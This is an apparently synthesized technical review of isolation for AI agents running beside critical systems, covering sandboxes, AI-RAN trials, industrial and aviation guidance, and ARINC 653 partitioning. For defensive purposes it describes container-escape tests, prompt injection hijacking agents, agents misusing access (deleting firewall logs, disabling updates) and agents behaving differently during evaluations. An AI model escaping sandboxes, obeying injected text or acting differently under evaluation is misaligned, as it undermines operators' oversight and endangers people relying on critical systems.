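# Isolation guarantees for AI agents that share infrastructure with critical systems

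## What isolation means, and how AI agents are isolated now

In computing, isolation means that one program can affect or observe another only in ways that someone has allowed. Engineers rely on it whenever programs of unequal importance run on one computer, as they do in aircraft, cars and factory machines. AI agents now need isolating too. An AI agent is a language model that issues commands through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The software around the model carries out the commands.

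*LITHE* (2026) describes a robot controlled by one ordinary Linux computer. A C++ program sends the robot a new command a thousand times a second, while Python programs with no fixed deadlines run on the same computer. In a demonstration on a physical robot, a simulated agent swapped in new control rules while the control program kept running. If such a robot works near people, its control program is part of a critical system, meaning one whose failure can cause death, serious damage or the loss of an essential service. If a language-model agent took over the Python side and could write and run its own code, it would share memory, processor time, devices and services with the control program, and could harm it through any of them.

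### What the agent and the controller share

If the agent's code can write to memory that the control program reads, a bug or a hostile write can corrupt the numbers that drive the motors. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in robots built on ROS, a widely used robotics framework that does not stop a fault in one part from spreading to others. A vision network produces an out-of-range value, nothing checks it, and the motors move into an unsafe region.

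Processor time matters because a correct command can arrive too late if other software is using the processor. This delay is usually called timing interference. Yen and colleagues timed an industrial arm whose control loop also ran a thousand times a second, first on a computer busy with perception software. They then replayed the same workload with a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer among several operating systems. The hypervisor gave the control loop its own processor cores and memory. Before the split, the worst cycle was off by 321.5 microseconds, and about 2% of cycles were off by more than 50. Afterward, the worst error was 32.8 microseconds. Neither run missed a whole cycle, so the arm had some slack.

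Devices can cause much worse delays, and the agent's own model may be responsible. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) examines a robot whose language model and motor control share an accelerator chip. When the chip could not interrupt the model's calculations, motor control missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory only reduced this to 72%, because a long calculation still occupied the chip. In the paper's simulated handling tasks, the robot finished about 88% at normal speed and 28% when its decisions took twenty times as long. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, warns that late control shows up as oscillation or missed grasps, which people easily blame on the vision software.

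Sharing hardware also lets information leak. A program can time its own operations and infer from small delays what its neighbour is doing, which makes the delays a timing channel. Even careful sandboxes can allow this. gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that several sandboxes may map the same file from the same host memory, and that the mechanism does not rule out such channels.

Services differ from the rest because an agent can cause harm through them without breaking any boundary. An agent with a valid password for a maintenance interface can log in and change a motor setting, which is misuse of access. Some agents need this sort of access to do their job. *Unlock optimization potential even more easily with advanced AI functions* (2025), from the automation company Beckhoff, advertises an agent that continuously watches a machine's process values and log files. Such an agent needs a connection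 to the machine's data wherever it runs.

### Why the agent starts inside

In an ordinary break-in, a large part of the attacker's work is getting any code to run on the target. An agent's operator gives it that ability, because the agent's job is to write and run code. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on this. Its test gives a model network access and a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights there, and checks whether the model can get out. The restricted environment is called a sandbox, and a sandbox escape occurs when something inside gains access to what the sandbox was meant to withhold.

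Someone other than the operator may also control the agent. Through prompt injection, text planted in a web page or a file can override the agent's instructions and make it run a stranger's commands with its owner's permissions. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists what the attacker can then reach: files, other processes, the network and any credentials available where the agent runs.

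### From process to separate machine

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much hardware and software must work correctly to maintain isolation. This is called the trusted computing base, and a smaller one is better because more code usually means more bugs. Published sizes may not include all of it. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a system for small embedded chips, counts the lines it adds but excludes the compiler and the standard C library, while acknowledging that its security depends on them too.

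**A process** is the weakest boundary. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each running program its own memory, but programs still share the kernel, the processor, and any files and network connections the user may open. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. Linux has about 350, and Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, point out that each is a possible way to attack the kernel. Filters can block some of them. *Sandlock* (2026) confines agent code with filters and similar Linux features that need no administrator rights, and aims to start in under ten milliseconds. It argues that a container is excessive for a Python snippet that runs for 50 milliseconds. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime also works at this level, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), and adds a proxy that filters network traffic by domain. The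 trusted computing base is still the entire kernel, and the developers of gVisor, a rival approach, describe a program behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise".

**A container** is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a private view of files, processes and network, with limits on memory and processor time. It shares the kernel as a plain process does, so its trusted computing base is no smaller than a plain process's, and also includes the tool that sets the container up, most often Docker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a framework for running agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, concludes that agents that execute generated code need stronger isolation, because one kernel flaw is enough for an escape. Marchand and colleagues nevertheless find Docker in much of the open-source agent software and in developers' local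 tools, while the largest providers typically use gVisor or microVMs.

**A container with a user-space kernel** places a second kernel between the program and the host kernel. In gVisor, which Google developed, a component called the Sentry intercepts the program's system calls and handles them. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and is written in Go, a memory-safe language. When a sandboxed program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table without passing the request to the host kernel. Other requests do require host calls, but the Sentry makes these itself and is limited to a short list. An attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. Sandboxed programs still share the host's processor and memory, and gVisor's *Security Model* leaves protection against hardware side channels and resource exhaustion to the host.

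**A microVM** is a small, fast-starting virtual machine that runs one workload with its own kernel. Amazon built Firecracker, the best-known example, to run many customers' code on the same servers, and *SideKernel* (2026) reports that the agent-sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use it. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside similar virtual machines. An agent that takes over its guest kernel still has to get through the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates the machine's devices, to reach the host. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) puts Firecracker's monitor at 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a traditional monitor. Kata works with several monitors, so the size of its trusted computing base depends on which one the operator chooses.

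Those 50,000 lines are only part of what Firecracker depends on. It uses KVM, a hypervisor inside the host's Linux kernel, so the host kernel belongs to the trusted computing base as well. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* says that host and guest share no kernel, which is true of the kernel the agent's programs talk to, but the host kernel is still at work underneath. Anjali and colleagues measured how much. They ran the same processor, network, memory and file workloads on each platform and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines executed:

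| Platform (2020 versions) | System calls allowed to the host kernel | Host-kernel lines executed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux process | all of about 350 | 63,163 |
| Linux container | all except 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 (68 with host networking) | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

The stronger sandboxes exercised more of the host kernel than a plain process did, but they restrict which requests the agent can make. The middle column is the better guide to that restriction. The ranking of gVisor below microVMs can still be disputed. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but they also argue that the host code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system safer.

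**A separate machine** shares no memory, processor or kernel with the critical system. Yen and colleagues describe this as the traditional arrangement in robotics, with microcontrollers for the motors and a Linux computer for perception. It becomes expensive as robots gain sensors, and every extra box adds wiring and more places to fail. The two machines still share the network and any service both can reach. The trusted computing base shrinks to the code that receives messages on the critical machine and whatever decides which messages get there. That can still be a lot of software, and an agent that finds a flaw in a reachable service can exploit it without escaping its own machine.

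### Faults, attacks and the evidence for a boundary

A boundary that stops accidents may not stop an attacker. Yen and colleagues protect the messages between their partitions with a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp, which together catch flipped bits, lost messages and stale ones. None of these is secret, so a hostile program with write access to the channel could compute all three for a forged message. Engineers can estimate how often accidental faults will occur, but an attacker looks for a case they overlooked and exploits it repeatedly.

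Agents fit neither description well, because they sometimes take unrequested actions that are neither random faults nor intended to cause harm. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and none of the access-control papers it covers deals with them. Designers of agent sandboxes mostly assume the worst. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious and can mount sophisticated attacks. That is sensible for security, but these designs tend not to address delay. *ClawLess* and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) both exclude denial of service, in which a program starves others of resources. This is a nuisance for a company protecting its files, but it may be the main danger for the robot arm.

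Airlock also provides an example of a guarantee, meaning a claim that holds under stated assumptions. It puts the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and the software that supervises it in another. Abdollahi and colleagues claim that the agent's file and network requests stay subject to the user's policy even after the agent has taken control of its own machine's kernel. This depends on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervising machine working correctly. The guarantee does not cover misuse of services that the policy permits, or rule out every timing channel. A reader can check each assumption, but the guarantee fails if any of them is false. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They assume that their trusted components contain no vulnerabilities, and add that no such software or hardware exists in practice.

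A track record is a different sort of evidence, a count of what has happened so far. Lu and colleagues count 37 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in standard Docker containers over ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity. They count one for user-space kernels such as gVisor. The gap suggests that user-space kernels may be safer, but gVisor was still a new platform in 2020, and a count of known flaws depends on how hard people have looked. Marchand and colleagues' escape rates are also this kind of evidence, as are many timing results. *LITHE* gives a "worst case execution time" of 98.3 microseconds for handing over a command, but that is the longest time observed under heavy load. Strictly, a worst-case execution time is an upper bound that no run can exceed, and observing runs cannot establish such a bound.

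Three older fields aim to provide guarantees for computers that run both critical and less critical programs. Aircraft engineers divide a flight computer into partitions, each with a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices, and assemble evidence to convince certification authorities that a failure in one partition will not spread to another. Separation kernels are small operating-system cores that let partitions interact only through permitted channels. Researchers who work on them prove mathematically that one partition's actions do not affect what another can observe unless policy allows it. Scheduling theorists study mixed-criticality systems, where functions that need different levels of assurance run on the same hardware. They calculate in advance whether the critical tasks will meet their deadlines when other tasks overrun.

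## Where AI agents and critical systems share equipment: deployment records and official guidance

Mobile networks provide the clearest published cases of AI programs sharing processors with an essential service, though most are still trials. In factories and power plants, language models typically run on the business network and use data that the control systems send out, while smaller machine-learning models run much closer to the machinery. Government agencies advise operators to keep language models away from safety decisions, but most of their guidance is voluntary.

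### Mobile networks

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that exchanges signals with phones. Its software must process those signals within tight time limits, and if it fails, people nearby may be unable to call for help. An AI-RAN runs this software on servers with graphics processors that can also run AI applications. Nokia, which sells such software, presents AI-RAN as a way for operators to combine equipment and earn money from new AI services.

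Some trials have tested only the radio software. Telecompaper's *Nvidia updates on AI-RAN telco projects at Berlin event* reports that T-Mobile US held the world's first live AI-RAN call from a site in Bellevue, Washington. 凤凰网's *英伟达联手诺基亚推进AI-RAN，T-Mobile完成全球首次商用网络通话* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the equipment as a commercial Nvidia server, Nokia's radio software, T-Mobile's existing core network and ordinary smartphones. It mentions no AI application running during the call. The call is therefore evidence that the radio software works on this hardware, but not that it works alongside an AI program. The Finnish operator Elisa tested both together outdoors, running voice calls, mobile data and video analysis at once on a single Nvidia platform.

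Other trials have included language models. TahawulTech reports that at T-Mobile's research centre, a Nokia radio supported equipment that handled generative AI queries and video captioning on an Nvidia platform. SoftBank's *From Proof-of-Concept to Commercial Deployment of AI-RAN* describes a test on a Japanese university campus in which one server handled the radio processing for 20 cells, the areas a mobile network divides its coverage into. Demonstrations there included four-legged robots that used language models, and AI applications for autonomous driving.

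At Dignity Health Sports Park, a stadium complex in California, Nokia's radio software shared on-site infrastructure with "Vision AI agents". The agents counted vehicles in the car parks, raised safety alerts and let staff search camera footage in plain language. These tasks need much less freedom than writing and running code, so the trial is weak evidence of how a coding agent would behave there.

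SoftBank divides the hardware with an orchestrator, a program that moves computing resources between AI and radio work as each needs them. It has published the orchestrator's core function as open-source software, which operators can use across many server clusters. Allocating resources this way does not guarantee isolation. SoftBank gives no upper bound on how long AI work can delay the radio software, and does not explain what stops an AI application from reading or changing the radio software's memory. The system may well have both protections, but outsiders cannot assess them from this account. In a separate trial with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, SoftBank runs the AI in an environment cut off from external networks, which helps keep outsiders away from the AI but does not separate the AI from the radio software beside it.

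Commercial service is close but has mostly not arrived. NVIDIA earlier said that SoftBank aimed to release its own AI-RAN product worldwide in 2026, and SoftBank now aims to use the system in its commercial network from fiscal 2026 onward. Nokia planned field-trial units for late 2026 and its first commercial products for 2027, according to Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026). BT and Deutsche Telekom also plan field trials in 2027. In late November, T-Mobile promised another test but named no vendor, frequency band or performance targets, according to de Looper's *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end* (2026).

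Narrower machine learning has got further. ABI Research's *AI Moves into Commercial RAN* describes a trial by SoftBank and Ericsson in SoftBank's live network, where a model chose the modulation and coding, which is roughly how densely to pack data into the signal and how much error correction to add. Download speeds rose by about 10% on average and by up to 50%. Because the model is part of the radio software, it makes little sense to isolate it from the function it controls. Engineers have to check that it makes good choices in time. Unlike a language-model agent, it has no command line and cannot start other tasks on its own.

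Agents are also starting to work on mobile networks from outside the radio equipment. In February 2026, Nokia (2026) announced an agent-based system, built with Amazon Web Services, for network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different levels of service. The system analyses event, traffic, incident and map data so that operators can adapt their slices to demand. Nokia says it works in a live 5G network, and the operators du and Orange are the first to explore it in theirs. The agent and the critical system share a service, so if an operator lets the agent change slices directly, a bad decision could leave an important slice without enough capacity even if the agent never escapes its sandbox. An attacker could also cause such a decision by hiding instructions in data the agent reads, such as an event listing (prompt injection).

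### Industrial control and power

Factories, power stations and water plants depend on operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The most detailed official text on AI in this setting is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and it published the guidance with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. They use the Purdue model, which arranges a site's computers in levels from the machinery up to the office, to show where AI fits:

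| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
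| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of exported plant data |

The agencies list established and potential uses together, so we cannot tell from the table how common any of them is. Sharing is closest at level 1, where a controller runs a model on the same device as its control program. Such a model can give a wrong answer or take too long, but it only classifies or predicts. Language models are typically at levels 4 and 5, with at least one network boundary between them and the machinery.

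That separation is less firm than it appears in the table. Beckhoff's agent continuously reads a machine's process values, which come from the lower levels. CISA and its partners report that vendors are building AI directly into control equipment, including models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection. The agencies also expect devices with AI that can help engineer and modify the control itself. An operator who replaces a device could therefore end up with AI closely connected to control without having decided to install an agent.

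### What the agencies ask for

CISA and its partners want data to leave the control network without giving the AI system a standing connection back in. The control network pushes readings out, ideally through a one-way transfer, and the AI works on a copy. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no ready-made path to the machinery. This design suits the guidance's fictional example, a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, but not an agent that changes settings, because that agent needs to send commands back.

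For AI that acts on equipment, the agencies recommend human involvement, safety thresholds and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. They caution that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They encourage operators to ask vendors for products that can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and for control over when AI features are on.

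The guidance is less specific about programs that share a computer. The agencies say that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of control systems, and that adding AI to cloud-based supervisory systems can delay data. They advise testing for such delays but set no limit on how much delay an AI program may cause. Their advice on separation is mainly about networks, so it does little for a controller that runs a model on its own processor.

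The document states that all of this is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI, which might otherwise fill in the details, mostly address ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

Newer guidance deals specifically with language-model agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, says in its introduction that agentic AI increasingly operates across critical infrastructure and defence, and supports "mission-critical capabilities". The introduction names no deployments, so readers cannot check this official judgement. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. If the claim about current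 use is accurate, some organisations are already going further than the agencies advise.

Several of the risks in the guidance involve agents misusing legitimate access. An agent meant to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another hypothetical case, an agent that installs software patches also deletes the firewall's logs, because a malicious insider added that request to the prompt and the agent's permissions allowed it. The agencies therefore recommend narrow permissions, human approval for high-stakes actions and automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. They also note that agents may behave differently during evaluations, which weakens any safety case that depends mainly on testing the agent.

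For isolation, the agencies recommend that operators segment systems to limit the damage from a failure, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and keep agents in enclaves from which they cannot alter logs. None of these recommendations specifies a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer. The main points of further advice in July 2026, on agents for cyber defence, also do not specify an isolation technology. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the advice calls for isolating agents and strictly controlling how systems interact, while the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring and a means of halting an agent.

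### Containers as a security boundary

Guidance on containers in general covers the technology in more detail. MITRE, a US non-profit that publishes security guidance for embedded devices, reports that engineers generally consider containers weaker than virtualization because containers share a kernel. It asks manufacturers to weigh this risk against the performance overhead, rather than telling them to avoid containers, and adds that a device can use both.

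Windows containers can run with or without a hypervisor around them. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) notes that Microsoft regards only those with a hypervisor as a security boundary. For Linux workloads that need stronger isolation, raesene suggests gVisor, Kata Containers or a cloud service in which the provider handles isolation. With the cloud service, the customer has no server to secure but has to trust the provider's boundary.

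Some container rules are binding. *Security Standard Containerisation*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, sets minimum technical measures that the department's containerised systems must have. The standard protects only that department's systems and data, so it does not bind a factory or mobile operator that wants to run an agent in a container.

### Machine learning in aviation

Aviation is moving toward binding rules for AI. The EU's AI Act is already law, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is a non-binding consultation document. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for specific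 areas of aviation.

The framework covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which collaborates with one. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, it builds on the agency's earlier guidance for machine learning at these levels. A component that highlights something for a pilot to check would be a simple example of Level 1. An agent that pursues a goal for hours without supervision would be hard to fit into either level.

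EASA wants evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions its developers designed it for. According to a 2026 EASA paper, this involves defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring, control over changes, and checks on data quality and representativeness. Developers must also link this evidence to the aviation safety assessment, so a model's accuracy on a test set would not be enough by itself.

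This approach works best when developers can specify what the component should do. A vision model that detects runways has a definable task, and engineers can test it in different weather and light. An agent that writes its own programs is much harder to assess this way because nobody can list those programs in advance. Its developers would have to rely more on limiting what it can affect, whatever it does. Partitioning serves this purpose in aircraft computers.

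## Certification evidence: partitioning in aircraft computers

Airliners have relied on partitioning since the 1990s to keep a fault in one program from spreading to others on the same computer. The evidence for it consists mostly of documents, analyses and tests, which an aviation authority reviews before approving the aircraft.

### From separate computers to a shared one

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) and flight management. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, points out that this design, called a federated architecture, naturally limits how far a fault can spread because the functions share so little. If the autothrottle's computer fails, the autopilot may lose a source of data, but the autopilot's designers can plan for that.

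Giving each function its own processors requires a lot of equipment. Critical functions run on several processors at once in case one fails, so a large airliner of the 1990s could have as many as 50 processors across its major functions. A single faulty processor could still prevent take-off, because processors from other functions could not replace it. The separation also led to poorly coordinated control. The autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, but thrust and pitch affect each other, so in turbulence each system kept disrupting the other.

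Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one shared computer system. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) describes an early example on the Boeing 777, a system that handles flight, thrust and communications management as well as maintenance information. The Boeing 787 also uses IMA.

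These functions need different levels of assurance, and DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, defines five. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence and cost more to meet.

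Without partitioning, a Level D maintenance program could corrupt the memory of a Level A flight-control program on the same computer, so engineers would have to develop both to Level A. With partitioning, each program needs only the evidence for its own level. Rushby, writing about the previous edition of the standard, adds that the cost of Level A discourages engineers from including helpful extras such as continuous self-tests. The software that enforces the partitions still has to meet the level of the most critical program on the computer.

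Rushby advises against letting even two Level A programs share a computer without partitions, because it is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job. The Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. A program with this sort of bug can go on working normally, so tests of that program alone may not reveal the damage.

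### How ARINC 653 divides the computer

ARINC 653 is an industry standard for the interface between a partitioned operating system and the programs it runs. The standard dates from 1997. *Towards a lightweight ARINC-653 research platform based on a nanokernel* (Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes, 2026) uses the 2024 edition of the standard's core part. The system integrator, the company that combines the programs, fills in configuration tables that fix each partition's memory, processor time, communications and fault response.

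Each partition gets fixed regions of memory. Its programs run in a restricted processor mode, in which hardware called the memory management unit checks every address they use against tables that only the kernel can change. If the maintenance program tries to write to flight control's memory, the hardware blocks the write and the kernel takes over.

To show that this protection works, a tester has to check the memory layout and also attempt a forbidden write to confirm that it fails. Lefebvre and colleagues adapted a small open-source kernel and gave each of two partitions one megabyte for code and one for data. They then compared the planned addresses with those in use, and all of them matched. This shows that the partitions were in the right place, but not that a forbidden write would fail.

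The operating system runs the partitions in windows of processor time, following a fixed, repeating sequence. Within its window, each partition schedules its own tasks by priority. The integrator can prepare several sequences for different modes of operation, but only one is active at a time, and engineers design and verify all of them in advance.

Partitions communicate through ports, which the integrator connects by defining channels in the configuration tables. A partition can send data to another through its ports only if the tables contain a channel between them. A sampling port keeps only the latest message, which suits a regularly updated reading such as airspeed. A queuing port keeps messages in order, which suits data that the receiver must not miss. The channel controls where a message can go, but the receiving program still has to check that the message's contents make sense.

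The operating system also includes a health monitor, which detects faults and responds as specified in the tables. It can ignore a fault, restart one task, restart the whole partition, reset the entire computer or call a special routine. The integrator has to choose carefully, since resetting the computer for a maintenance fault would also interrupt flight control.

Rushby recommends keeping the shared kernel minimal and giving each partition its own operating-system services. Isolation then depends only on the kernel and the hardware, so a maintenance partition can use a large, complicated operating system without adding it to the trusted computing base of flight control. MicroVMs apply a similar idea, although their host kernel is usually much larger than an aircraft kernel.

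### An endless loop in a 100 ms frame

Suppose an integrator divides every 100 milliseconds as follows. The numbers are invented and leave out the short time the kernel needs to switch partitions.

| Window | Partition | Normal operation | During the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 ms | Flight control | Calculates control commands | Unchanged |
| 40–70 ms | Display | Updates the screens | Unchanged |
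| 70–90 ms | Maintenance | Records equipment faults | Endless loop |
| 90–100 ms | Spare | Idle | Idle |

At 70 ms the kernel sets a hardware timer for 20 ms and starts the maintenance partition. At 75 ms a bug sends the maintenance program into an endless loop, but at 90 ms the timer interrupts it and returns control to the kernel. The program cannot switch the timer off, because only the kernel runs in the processor mode that allows this. The kernel saves the partition's state, leaves the last 10 ms idle and starts flight control on time at 100 ms.

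Flight control starts at 0, 100, 200 and 300 ms whether or not the maintenance program works. At 170 ms the kernel returns to the maintenance partition. If the program is still looping, it wastes another 20 ms, but if the health monitor has restarted the partition, the program runs from the beginning. The only direct loss is the maintenance work. If the display shows maintenance messages, however, its designers must make sure it can detect when one is out of date.

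This predictability makes the computer slower to react. If a pilot presses a button at 41 ms, flight control cannot respond until 100 ms, even though the processor is idle for part of that time. Shorter, more frequent windows would reduce the wait, but each switch between partitions takes time. Rushby considered running every partition a thousand times a second and concluded that ordinary processors of the day would spend all their capacity on switching.

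The example also depends on the timer working whatever the faulty program does. On the Magellan spacecraft, a design fault in the kernel led to a runaway loop that only reset the watchdog timer, which was meant to catch runaway programs. Some ordinary processors have also had flaws that let a restricted program halt the whole chip. Rushby cites a list of 102 bugs reported by 1995 in versions of Intel's 80x86 processors, and advises engineers to learn the flaws of the exact version they use. Finally, partitioning guarantees flight control its 40 ms window, but engineers need a separate timing analysis to show that 40 ms is long enough for it to finish its work.

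### What counts as robust partitioning

Rushby's proposed "Gold Standard" for partitioning requires a shared computer to contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions. Designers can use this as a benchmark, but a software supplier cannot test a program on an ideal system that does not exist. Rushby therefore offered an alternative requirement that the behaviour and performance of software in one partition must not depend on the software in the others. A supplier can test this by running its program on the real computer while the other partitions are empty or contain simple stand-ins.

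The alternative needs an exception for intended messages, since flight control should respond when a sensor partition sends a new reading. It covers performance as well as data, so memory protection alone does not satisfy it. A maintenance program that delays flight control breaks the partitioning, even if it never touches flight control's memory.

Official guidance adopts much the same benchmark. The main document is DO-297, which the standards body RTCA published in 2005 to guide the development and certification of IMA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it, with additions. The FAA's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* describes the main safety purpose of IMA certification as showing that functions are as isolated and independent as they would be in a federated architecture. According to the draft, this depends on allocating shared resources properly, robust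 partitioning that also detects or mitigates violations, and preventing faults from spreading between applications.

An operating system that complies with ARINC 653 does not necessarily provide robust partitioning, according to a specification quoted by Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools. The standard defines what partitioning services should do, but much of the difficulty is in how a particular kernel and processor provide them.

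### Di Vito's formal model

*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998), written for NASA, turned the comparison with separate computers into a mathematical requirement. Security researchers already had a formal property called noninterference, which requires that removing one user's instructions not change what another user sees. Di Vito considered this too strict for aircraft, where partitions are supposed to exchange some data. His model instead compares a program's results on the shared computer with its results on its own computer.

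Let *C* be the list of commands that the shared computer executes, each labelled with the application that issued it. Let *D(C)* be the list of results from executing them in order. For any such list *X*, let *P(X, a)* keep only the entries that belong to application *a*. For every application *a*, the model requires that:

*P(D(C), a) = D(P(C, a))*

On the left, the computer runs everything together, and we then pick out the results for *a*. On the right, we pick out the commands for *a* first and run them alone. If the two lists of results differ, another application has affected *a*.

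Di Vito illustrates this with two small applications. The first reads 7 from a sensor, adds 1 and sends the answer to an actuator, a device that moves something. The second does the same with 12. By mistake, both store their answer at memory location 1001. If the first application finishes before the second starts, the actuators correctly receive 8 and 13, and nobody notices the mistake. But if the second application takes over the processor just after the first calculates 8, it stores 13 in the same place, and the first sends 13 to its actuator when it resumes. The first application's results are then 7, 8 and 13, whereas they are 7, 8 and 8 when it runs alone.

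A test that used only the first order would have passed, so a proof about every possible order is valuable. Di Vito proved that the requirement holds for any list of commands that follows certain access rules. In his simplest design, each memory location or other resource belongs to at most one application, the allocation never changes, and the applications do not communicate. He checked the proof with PVS, a program for writing and verifying formal proofs, and then did the same for designs with shared resources and with communication between partitions.

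The theorems apply to simplified designs, so an engineer still has to show that a real kernel and processor behave like the model. Proofs about kernel code go further towards showing this. The model also covers only memory and similar resources. A design could satisfy it and still let the maintenance program take all the processor time, so the model cannot establish the result of the endless-loop example.

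### What a certifier examines

Under DO-297, the evidence builds up in stages. The supplier of the computer and operating system documents the resources that applications will share and the mechanisms that protect them. Each application supplier states what its application needs and shows that it stays within the computer's rules. The integrator then checks that all the applications can run together and that the configuration gives each one what its supplier said it needs. The final stage is installation in the aircraft.

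Several companies may work on one aircraft computer, so certifiers spend much of their effort on what each company assumes about the others. The *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008) gives the example of an application that has to run every 50 ms. The integrator has to trace that requirement to the operating system's schedule, the tool that produced the schedule and any other programs it affects.

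The configuration tables need as much scrutiny as the code, because even a kernel with no bugs will enforce a wrong table. If an integrator accidentally gives the maintenance partition write access to flight control's memory, the isolation fails. The FAA's draft lists faulty configurations among its main concerns about IMA.

Krodel and Romanski also recommend a partitioning vulnerability assessment, in which engineers look for every way one partition could affect another. It covers obvious shared resources such as main memory and less obvious ones such as caches, message queues and registers on the chip. Engineers then trace each shared resource to all the programs that depend on it, which helps them find single failures that would disable several functions at once.

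Timing evidence is harder to obtain. A program may run more slowly at the start of its window because another partition has filled the cache, the processor's small, fast memory, with its own data. Engineers add a margin for this and for the time the kernel takes to switch partitions. Application suppliers cannot calculate the margin alone because it depends on the operating system's internals. The operating system's supplier could provide tables for estimating these delays, but Krodel and Romanski warn that the amount of data would be overwhelming for all but the simplest systems.

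Tests cover ordinary operation, deliberate errors and combinations of applications. Engineers use models for communication failures that are impossible to reproduce on the physical equipment. Robust partitioning can reduce testing. Draft FAA guidance describes a system as composable if adding a new application does not invalidate earlier verification of the existing ones. It therefore lets a manufacturer verify applications separately instead of always testing the complete set. This saves a great deal of work, but if the partitioning analysis is wrong, the separate tests may also be misleading.

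The FAA's circulars describe one acceptable way to meet the binding regulations, and a manufacturer can propose another. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), which the draft would replace, also builds on DO-297, as does EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* in Europe.

### Interrupts, direct memory access and shared devices

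Robust partitioning is hardest to achieve when hardware can act outside the current partition's time window or memory. *System considerations for robust time and space partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan, 2008) demonstrated such problems on a sample system running VxWorks 653, a commercial ARINC 653 operating system, and showed how to correct them.

An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop and attend to a device. In the invented frame, a maintenance device might send one at 20 ms, during flight control's window. Even if the kernel only records it for later, flight control loses a little time. If each interrupt takes 10 microseconds, a hundred take 1 ms, and a broken device that sends 4,000 uses the whole 40 ms window.

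The integrator could lengthen the window to allow for the expected number of interrupts. Flight control would then depend on the maintenance supplier's estimate, which a broken device could easily exceed. Rushby prefers either to block the device's interrupts until its own partition is running, or to have that partition check the device regularly instead of using interrupts. Some processors cannot block interrupts selectively enough, so engineers have to consider this limitation when they choose the hardware.

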